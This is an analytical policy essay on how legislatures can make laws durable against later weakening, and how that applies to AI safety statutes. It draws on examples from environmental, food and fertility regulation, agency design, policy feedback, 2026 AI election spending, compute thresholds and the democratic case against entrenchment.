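A legislature can limit what later officials do to its law, but it has much less control over what later legislators do. In 1879, the US Supreme Court considered an Ohio law that had "permanently established" a county seat. It ruled that the state legislature could still move the seat, because each legislature has the same power to repeal laws as its predecessors had to pass them. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) use the case to explain why most American lawyers think Congress can't pass a statute that can't be repealed or that takes a two-thirds vote to amend. Britain's Parliament can't bind its successors either.

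They call such attempts formal entrenchment. In functional entrenchment, politicians make change harder without altering the voting rules, for example by strengthening a law's allies or moving decisions to a body that opponents can't easily control. The law professor Richard Lazarus, whose work they discuss, wanted a climate statute that would outlast the majority behind it. He rejected a ban on repeal as legally doubtful and too extreme, and instead proposed tying the statute to a treaty, creating emissions permits whose owners would defend it, and shielding the officials in charge from short-term economic pressure.

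Lawyers and political scientists mostly recommend provisions that constrain officials. These provisions raise the political penalty for weakening a law (K in the earlier model), and they raise it more for quiet methods, such as conversion and non-enforcement, than for open repeal.

### Duties written into the statute

Officials can rewrite regulations, but they can't remove a duty that legislators have written into the statute. A detailed statute therefore blocks conversion.

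The Delaney clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, imposes an unusually rigid duty of this kind. It prohibits food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, and Congress applied the same rule to colourings in 1960. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration tried to approve two cosmetic dyes because it considered the danger trivial. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than one in 19 billion. In 1987, a federal appeals court accepted that the risk was tiny but ruled that the statute allowed no exception.

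The case also shows the drawback of that rigidity, since banning the dye protected practically nobody. Strict court rulings on pesticide residues later helped persuade Congress to exempt those residues from the clause in 1996. A fixed computing threshold in an AI law can have the opposite problem and leave out dangerous models. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. This lets officials extend the duties to more models but not remove the duties.

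### Deadlines with automatic consequences

Officials can weaken a law by never finishing the rules needed to carry it out. A deadline alone does little to stop them. A 1985 study by the Environmental Law Institute and another research group found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress had set. A stronger provision also specifies what happens if the agency is late.

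In 1984, after Anne Gorsuch's time at the EPA, Congress told the agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes that companies were burying. It also banned burying any listed waste that still had no standard on 8 May 1990, which gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. The EPA signed the last large set on the day of the deadline, although it extended the deadline for many wastes by up to two years because there were too few treatment plants.

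The automatic consequence works best if it falls on people who would otherwise gain from delay. The EU's AI Act got this wrong, because companies would have suffered when the standards bodies were late. The Act allowed the Commission to issue its own specifications if the standards were late. Legislators could have required it to do so by a set date, though a later majority could still have moved that date.

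### More than one enforcer

If a statute lets only one authority enforce it, a government can stop enforcement by cutting that authority's staff or replacing its head. Legislators can guard against this by also giving enforcement powers to other public bodies or letting private people sue.

Several American environmental laws allow citizens to sue polluters. When the EPA cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, environmental groups began a campaign of lawsuits under the Clean Water Act. The act required factories to report their discharges regularly, so a group could often prove a violation from the company's own figures. Disclosure duties in AI law could serve the same purpose, but a company's published safety plan won't show whether its staff followed it. Whistleblowers can provide some of that information. CSIS found protection for them in most of the frameworks it compared, though not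 in New York's RAISE Act.

Courts can narrow the right to sue. In 1987, the Supreme Court held that citizens couldn't bring Clean Water Act cases over violations that were wholly in the past. Plaintiffs in federal courts also have to show that a violation harmed them or is about to. This would be hard to show under a law against AI catastrophes, because a company could skip its safety tests for years before anyone was hurt. Legislators often leave out the right to sue because companies strongly oppose it, and a bill that keeps it may lose its majority.

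### A regulator that ministers can't easily control

Legislators can assign a law to a regulator whose only purpose is safety, so that officials don't have to balance safety against a growth objective. They can also appoint its leaders for fixed terms, which makes it harder for a new government to replace them, and fund it from fees, which makes it harder to weaken the regulator through the annual budget.

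American agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, often after their opponents gained power. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, compared agencies by how well Congress had insulated them from the president and found that the insulated ones lasted significantly longer. Only 14% of the agencies had leaders with fixed terms, and 9% could avoid the normal White House budget review.

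His explanation is that insulation keeps an agency's policy close to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close the agency. Insulation therefore gives little protection if Congress itself has turned to competitiveness. Lewis writes that if new legislation can pass, "all attempts at insulating are useless". In 1938, Senator Harry Truman argued for putting waterways under the independent Interstate Commerce Commission because transport "should be no political football", but Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

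The effect of insulation is also hard to separate from that of the politics that produced it. Congress may insulate agencies that already have powerful supporters, and those supporters may be why the agencies survive. Lewis controls for each agency's type and for political conditions when Congress or the president created it, but he had no direct measure of its support. He also counts an agency as terminated when its work moves elsewhere, which happens in nearly every termination, so his results are better evidence of how long organisations last than of how long their duties do.

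A president can take control of an agency without abolishing it. Presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, despite its members' fixed terms, according to research that Lewis cites. Donald Trump moved faster at the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025, he dismissed both of its Democratic members, although the statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court let one of those dismissals take effect before deciding whether it was lawful.

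In Britain, a government with a majority can change the law far more easily, so insulation should matter less. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) followed 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008. Bodies that governments had created to make regulation credible were less likely than others to close in any given year. Surprisingly, a change of party in government made no difference. The study's explanation is that closing a trusted regulator damages a government's own reputation, for example with investors who relied on stable rules. This may be right, but classifying the bodies took a lot of judgement. Working separately, the two researchers agreed on a body's main purpose only 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

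### The fertility regulator that survived

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is one of the few safety regulators that a government publicly said it would abolish and then kept. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody in Britain may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from the HFEA. The act also prohibits keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

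Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act six years after a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a licensing authority. The committee wanted to permit research and fertility treatment within limits the public could trust. Ministers appoint members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for no more than three years at a time, and neither its chair nor deputy chair may be a doctor or embryo researcher. The HFEA inspects clinics and keeps a register of treatments and donors. Most of its income comes from fees clinics pay.

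The Labour government first tried to replace the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 2004, by merging it with the regulator of human tissue. A parliamentary committee rejected that plan in 2007, and ministers dropped it. In July 2010, the new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats announced that it would abolish the HFEA by 2015. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, would take over most of the HFEA's work, and a new body would oversee research. The government wanted to save money and reduce the number of public bodies. Some fertility doctors, including Robert Winston, had long complained about the HFEA's bureaucracy.

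Greasley and Hanretty found that bodies were more likely to close under right-wing governments and when public debt was high, and both conditions applied in the HFEA's case. But they also found that regulators and substantial bodies with their own legal identity tended to last longer, and the HFEA was both.

Ministers couldn't simply close the HFEA because a statute had created it. The Public Bodies Act 2011 made this easier by giving them a power to transfer its functions, but they still had to consult, conclude that a transfer would remove no necessary protection, and win a vote in both houses. These steps gave opponents time to object. Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, argued in the House of Lords for keeping it. In March 2012, the Commons committee that monitors public spending advised against giving the HFEA's work to the Care Quality Commission, which was struggling with its existing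 duties.

The government consulted on the transfer that summer, and most respondents opposed it. In January 2013, the government announced that the HFEA would stay but would have to find savings.

The statute and the consultation probably gained the HFEA the two and a half years it needed, but they can't have been enough on their own. The Audit Commission, which checked the accounts of English councils, also had a statute and was funded mostly by fees, yet ministers announced its abolition in August 2010 and it closed in 2015. Many councils resented it, while the HFEA had defenders among patients, clinics and researchers. Clinics pay for their licences but also benefit from them, because a licence shows the public that a clinic works within accepted limits. People conceived with donated eggs or sperm also rely on the register to learn about their donors. The HFEA was also lucky that its proposed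 replacement was in trouble at the time.

If the transfer had gone ahead, the 14-day limit and the licence requirement would still have been law, but it was unclear how well a larger body with many other tasks would have enforced them.

The Food Standards Agency, another British regulator, survived with fewer duties. After the 2010 election, the press reported that ministers might abolish it. They kept it for food safety but took away food labelling and checks that food was what sellers claimed. Greasley and Hanretty report that when horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, Parliament's auditors linked the scandal to those changes.

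### Reasons that a court can check

A duty to give reasons requires an agency to publish its proposal, consider objections and explain its decision. Opponents can then ask a court to overturn a badly explained change. The duty mainly blocks conversion, and it is why the Reagan administration had to reconsider passive restraints in cars after *State Farm*.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use procedural requirements to control agencies they have no time to watch. If an agency has to announce its plans in advance, the groups that supported a law can warn legislators before the plans take effect. Procedure also affects outcomes by setting who has the burden of proof. A drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But under American chemicals law at the time, the EPA had to show that a chemical was dangerous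 before restricting it, and it restricted very few.

Levinson and Sachs describe later work in which the same three scholars applied this idea to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main American law on how agencies make rules. Democrats feared they would lose the presidency in 1948, and slower procedures would make it harder for a Republican president to undo the New Deal's regulatory policies. Truman won that election, but Republicans won the presidency in 1952.

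The procedures don't always favour the people legislators had in mind. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the theory on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health programme for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. Olson's logic suggests this is because people facing a large loss have the best reason to send in detailed comments. A long consultation on AI rules could likewise give the most influence to companies that want weaker rules.

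A duty to explain changes also slows agencies that want to make rules stricter. It does little to stop agencies from leaving rules unenforced, which American judges rarely review. It also doesn't bind legislators, who were free to amend the EU AI Act without an impact assessment.

### The same duty at several levels

A duty is harder to undo if several governments have imposed it. If one state repeals it, a national company is still bound by the others, and the company may find it cheaper to follow one set of procedures everywhere than to maintain two. Carmakers provide some evidence of this. In 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep cutting their cars' emissions faster than the first Trump administration was planning to require. If the courts upheld California's rules, the companies would have had to meet them anyway, both there and in the states that had copied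 them.

This protection fails when a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to regulate. In June 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions that cancelled the federal permission for California's newest car and truck emissions standards. State AI laws face the same danger from federal preemption, unless Congress sets only minimum requirements that states can exceed.

A government can also commit itself internationally. Levinson and Sachs describe the Basel Accords, in which central banks agreed on minimum capital for banks, as a kind of double entrenchment. The Federal Reserve is already independent of Congress's daily politics, and it would also face diplomatic consequences for going below the minimum. But those consequences are weaker when other countries hesitate, as Britain's delay of the latest Basel rules suggests. Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact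 on AI would have the same weakness if major AI powers stayed out or stopped complying.

### Short gaps before duties apply

A law that applies soon after it passes leaves opponents little time to postpone it, and companies that have begun to comply have less to gain from weakening it.

The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-care law of 2010, shows the danger of long gaps between a law's passage and its effects. Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive, but people noticed some of the costs sooner. The law survived but lost several of its cost controls, including a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

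California's SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it, whereas Colorado's first AI law was due to take effect more than 20 months after signing and never did. The comparison overstates how much the gap between signing and taking effect matters, because SB 53 required much that large developers already did. Legislators can more easily require quick compliance when a law's duties are light. A very short gap can also backfire if regulators haven't explained the duties, because opponents can cite widespread confusion as evidence against the law. Legislators could start simple duties, such as reporting incidents, within months and allow longer for those that need technical standards.

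### What current AI laws contain

The table gives the author's reading of five laws, not a measured score. It leaves out requirements to give reasons and court review because the laws mostly leave these to each place's general administrative law. None of the five appears to create a regulator as separate as the HFEA. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, New York's new office is part of its financial regulator, and the South Korean ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act also promotes the industry.

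| Provision | EU AI Act, as amended | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties in the statute | Mostly, but the Commission will write those for machinery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; the ministry supplies much of the detail |
| Fixed start date | Yes, though legislators have moved the high-risk dates once | Yes, and it has passed | Yes, 1 January 2027 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Yes, but the government deferred penalties |
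| More than one enforcer or outside check | The Commission and national authorities | Only the attorney general can seek penalties, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | The attorney general and an oversight office | Yearly independent audits | The ministry alone |
| Similar duties at another level | Little room for separate national rules | Overlaps with New York and Illinois, but open to federal preemption | Overlaps with California and Illinois, but open to federal preemption | Overlaps with California and New York, but open to federal preemption | None |
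| Gap between becoming law and applying | 12 months for general-purpose models; 40 or 48 months for high-risk systems | 3 months | About 12 months | About a year and a half for audits | 12 months, then at least 12 more without penalties |

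## Supporters, planned revision and the case against entrenchment

A legislature can remove any of these provisions if nobody objects, so a law's survival also depends on who would lose from its repeal. A law can itself increase the number of people with something to lose. Before Medicare, no major organisation represented older Americans. AARP gained millions of members by selling extra insurance to people on Medicare, according to EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021), and became one of the country's most powerful lobbies. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a law's effect on the groups that later defend or attack it.

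### Four reforms and what became of them

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is more useful here than most studies of welfare programmes, because safety laws seldom pay people benefits such as pensions. The book covers six American reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organised interests. Two of them lasted largely because they changed the industries they applied to.

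Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then deregulated the industry and set a date for the board to close, leaving no agency to defend the old system. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* reports that carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and companies invested in route networks designed for an open market. After these changes, few influential people still had a reason to bring the board back.

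In 1990, Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and gave them tradable allowances. Companies that cut their emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances, whose value depended on the law. A Democracy Journal review of Patashnik's book notes that the bargain behind the system outlasted the politicians who struck it.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 and the farm law of 1996 left the old interests in place. The tax act removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but legislators could still grant new ones as before. By 2005, Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform. The farm law cut subsidies, but large ones had returned by 2002, after crop prices fell. Kelman, who helped lead another of the six reforms, recounts Patashnik's observation that in such cases new policies often "smother" a reform that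 remains on the books.

Airline deregulation is an awkward model for AI because Congress secured it by closing a regulator, and a safety law needs one. The acid-rain programme is a closer match, but it fared worse later than the book suggests. Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that court decisions and the regulations that followed led the allowance market to collapse. The allowances that companies had saved lost most of their value. Emissions still stayed well below the 1990 cap because newer rules were stricter, so people remained protected after the market collapsed.

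There is also reason to doubt that policy feedback is common. Zach Freitas-Groff found no sign of it in his study of state referendums. Galvin and Thurston argue in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that policies don't automatically create the conditions for their own survival. Patashnik and Zelizer accept much of this in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, and repeat a colleague's complaint that researchers have mostly studied cases where feedback appeared.

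### Warning signs

In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) want policy analysts to ask whether a proposal would strengthen or undermine its own support, as well as whether it is effective and fair. They offer a checklist of risk factors and warning signs and apply it to the Affordable Care Act. One warning sign, which Patashnik described to the Niskanen Center, is that a policy benefits many people slightly and soon imposes large losses on a few. The table applies that sign to AI, along with four obstacles that Patashnik and Zelizer describe.

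| Warning sign | Earlier case | AI safety statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered gains and concentrated losses | The 1986 tax reform | Present: a few developers pay and everyone gains a little |
| Benefits that come late | Social Security: taxes began in 1937, but pensions were not due until 1942 | Present, and often worse, because nobody sees a prevented accident |
| Too little money to make a difference | Model Cities: plans for a dozen cities grew to cover 227 congressional districts with no extra funding | Present in Colorado, which budgeted for 0.4 of an employee |
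| Opponents keep their old ways of influencing policy | The 1986 tax reform | Present: companies can turn to courts, governors and Washington |
| Passage by a narrow or one-party majority | The Affordable Care Act | Absent in the EU, where Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the EU weakened its law despite that majority. Legislators can sometimes repair the fault in the second row. In 1939, Congress brought the first Social Security pensions forward to 1940 and made them more generous, which helped the programme survive.

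A law can also fail because people misunderstand it. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare and charged richer pensioners up to $800 a year for it. Opponents claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800, and support fell even among poorer pensioners who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the law about a year later. Democracy Journal puts more weight on well-off pensioners' genuine grievance that they had to pay for cover they already had.

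In his later book on such revolts, *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that a sustained backlash needs people with the motive, means and opportunity to fight a policy. Using New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019, he found that backlashes had become more common since the 1970s, partly because of polarisation. In a review also titled *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) objects that his definition of backlash includes ordinary lobbying by groups that expect to lose money. Her objection applies to AI companies, whose campaigns against safety laws look more like ordinary lobbying than a popular revolt. The companies still fit Patashnik's three conditions well, because they expect large costs, they have a great deal of money, and American government gives them many places to spend it.

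### Who gains from an AI safety law

Auditors have the most direct financial interest in keeping the law. Suppose ten developers each pay $5 million a year for the audits that Illinois will require. If four firms split that $50 million equally, each earns $12.5 million a year. But they earn nothing until the audits begin in 2028, so their lobby will be weakest before then, which is also when the requirement is easiest to postpone.

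Insurers could also benefit, since audits and incident reports would help them set prices. But they may not want to cover AI, which would leave them little reason to care whether developers test their models. In late 2025, some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies.

Workers and consumers have more to lose than most members of the public, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. Requiring notice can change that. Once Colorado's new law applies, people will learn that a system helped make a decision about them, and some will complain. Unions and consumer groups can then bring actual cases to legislators. Requiring a safety plan to be filed with a state office does not create supporters in this way.

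The leading AI laboratories have supported some laws and fought others, so none of them should be counted as a permanent supporter or opponent of regulation. A developer that already complies with a law also has an interest in binding its rivals to it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, but his company xAI later sued to block Colorado's law. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed the lighter SB 53, whose requirements were close to its existing practices. OpenAI and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta refused.

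### Money and votes in 2026

The split among the companies carried over into the congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules in place of state ones. Public First backed candidates who favoured stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First had raised $80 million so far, half of it from Anthropic.

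| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports a success rate of 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First. Leading the Future's rate is a weak measure of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners also don't share its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

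Leading the Future's clearest victory was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. It spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But the win also mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Two other state legislators known for AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress.

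Both networks largely stayed out of the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). An Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The November results are therefore a poor test of how much AI money can influence elections.

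They are somewhat better evidence about voters. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Days earlier, HR NEWS had described polls in which voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. People can call AI important when asked about it and still care more about prices. Much of the anger was also about data centres, which raise electricity bills and take up land, and voters who oppose them may have no opinion on incident reports.

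Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to how long it will last, and that organised groups matter more. Public opinion can still deter legislators from repealing a safety law. But groups like Leading the Future can succeed without winning over the public, because blocking or diluting a federal bill is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

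### When large companies like the law

The Civil Aeronautics Board shows what can go wrong when an industry defends its own regulation. Congress created the board's system in 1938 to bring order to a young industry. Over the next forty years, the board didn't admit a single new airline to the main national routes, which gave the large carriers good reason to support it. The statute was very durable by the measures this report uses for AI laws, but passengers paid higher fares.

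An AI safety law could protect large developers in a similar way. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Since California and New York exempt small developers, the burden would be heaviest for mid-sized companies just above the revenue threshold.

Large developers can also gain from a law even if it doesn't shut out competitors. They may support weak duties because these make stricter ones look unnecessary, or because a federal version would displace state laws. Auditors have a related conflict of interest, since the companies they check also pay them. They will defend the audit requirement more reliably than the standards that make audits hard to pass.

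A law can have company support and still benefit the public. Power companies that had cut their emissions wanted to keep the sulphur cap, which also benefited the public. The provisions a company defends reveal more than its support for the law as a whole. If a developer supports published safety plans but opposes outside access to its models, its support will help preserve only the plans. A law with several kinds of supporters is better protected, because whistleblowers, customers and consumer groups may object when companies and auditors agree to relax it.

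### The case against entrenchment

Durability can also lock in legislators' mistakes, which are especially likely with AI. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. If the Act had passed a year earlier and never been changed, it would have had no separate duties for the models that became the centre of the debate.

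Computing thresholds age particularly fast. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would, after t months, need

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8) calculations.

After three years, that is about 4.4 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months, which gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are. Even with the slowest halving time, such a model would fall well below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold based on training compute also doesn't account for gains from letting a finished model work longer on each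 problem.

The democratic objection applies even to a law without mistakes. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that people couldn't plan if laws kept expiring. Few people now accept Jefferson's rule, but his point has force against entrenching AI laws. Voters in 2040 will know far more about AI than legislators did in 2024, and it is hard to see why those legislators should decide for them.

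Defenders of durable laws can reply that when lobbyists persuade a legislature to weaken a law most people want kept, the change is not the choice of later voters. American opinion in 2026 makes this a practical concern, but the argument does not justify resisting a majority that openly campaigned to relax the rules.

Another reply is that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary duty and end its burden, but can't undo a catastrophe that a missing duty would have prevented. This is right about the worst risks but weaker elsewhere, because an unnecessary rule that delays a useful medical system also does irreversible harm. The argument therefore supports strong protection for duties aimed at catastrophe, and much less for the rest of a long AI statute.

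Separating a duty from its details also helps. Legislators could make it hard to abolish the requirement to test dangerous models but easy to change which models count and how companies test them. However, any power to update the details can be used to weaken them, so much depends on who holds that power and whether they can loosen the rules or only tighten them.

### Thresholds that a regulator can move

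The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold as technology improves, unless Parliament or member governments object. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The Commission can therefore act faster, while California's threshold could become outdated if legislators ignore the department's advice.

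A regulator that can lower a threshold can usually also raise it. Raising it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations would exempt a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ from the law, and the public would see only a technical notice. This danger is clearest in the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

Legislators could do the reverse and let the regulator lower the threshold on its own, but require a legislative vote to raise it. Harmless models might then stay covered until the legislature finds time to raise the threshold, and companies would cite every such case against the law.

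A formula that lowers the threshold automatically leaves officials no choice, but it can eventually set the threshold too low. If a threshold of 10²⁶ halved every eight months, it would fall to about 3 × 10²¹ in ten years, roughly a hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover an enormous number of small developers, and a capability that alarmed legislators at the start might be commonplace and well defended against. Legislators would probably suspend the formula, perhaps along with other parts of the law.

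### Scheduled reviews

Review clauses give legislators a chance to correct mistakes before complaints build up. They also give lobbyists advance notice, so companies can have cost figures ready by the review date, while most of the public won't know a review is taking place.

The timing of a review can bias its result further. Officials who review a law before its duties apply can collect forecasts of the cost but can't observe any benefit. A year after the duties take effect, companies will have paid to set up their procedures, but few accidents will have had time to happen or be prevented. For temporary programmes, Patashnik recommends short time limits on benefits that quickly win a strong constituency, and terms of at least a decade for programmes with scattered beneficiaries, which may need that long to become established. AI safety laws are of the second kind because their beneficiaries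 are scattered.

Legislators could therefore schedule the first full review for several years after the duties start, and handle urgent fixes separately. They could also require reviewers to consider stricter options and to publish data on incidents, inspections and compliance alongside cost estimates. These measures wouldn't stop a government from choosing reviewers who share its priorities, as the dispute over the Silicon Valley Bank reviews showed.

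### Loosening only on safety evidence

American law on appliance efficiency has a strict version of this idea. The Energy Department may not weaken a minimum standard once it has set one. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration required new home air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to lower this to 20%, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that it couldn't.

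A more flexible AI law could let the regulator relax a duty, but only if it found, on published evidence, that people would remain as safe. Competitiveness alone would not be enough to justify the change. The legislature could still change the law for any reason, but it would have to do so openly.

Deciding what counts as evidence is difficult. Developers run most of the tests and know most about their models, so a regulator without its own experts may have to rely on the companies asking for relief. A clean record can also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 30 models have caused no serious incident, a regulator still can't rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that nearly one new model in ten would cause one. Even with a 9.5% risk per model, there is about a 5% chance that 30 models would cause none. And if the duty kept those models safe, their record is a reason to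 keep it.

The same rule can preserve a bad requirement. Suppose companies have to file an expensive form that inspectors never use. The evidence against the form is about cost and usefulness rather than safety, so a regulator that reads its powers narrowly may decide it can't act. Legislators could allow cost evidence to change how companies meet a duty while requiring safety evidence to remove the duty. Companies would then have an incentive to present a removal as a change of method. A government that loses such an argument can also stop inspecting, and the regulator will then find few incidents to cite against the next request for relief.
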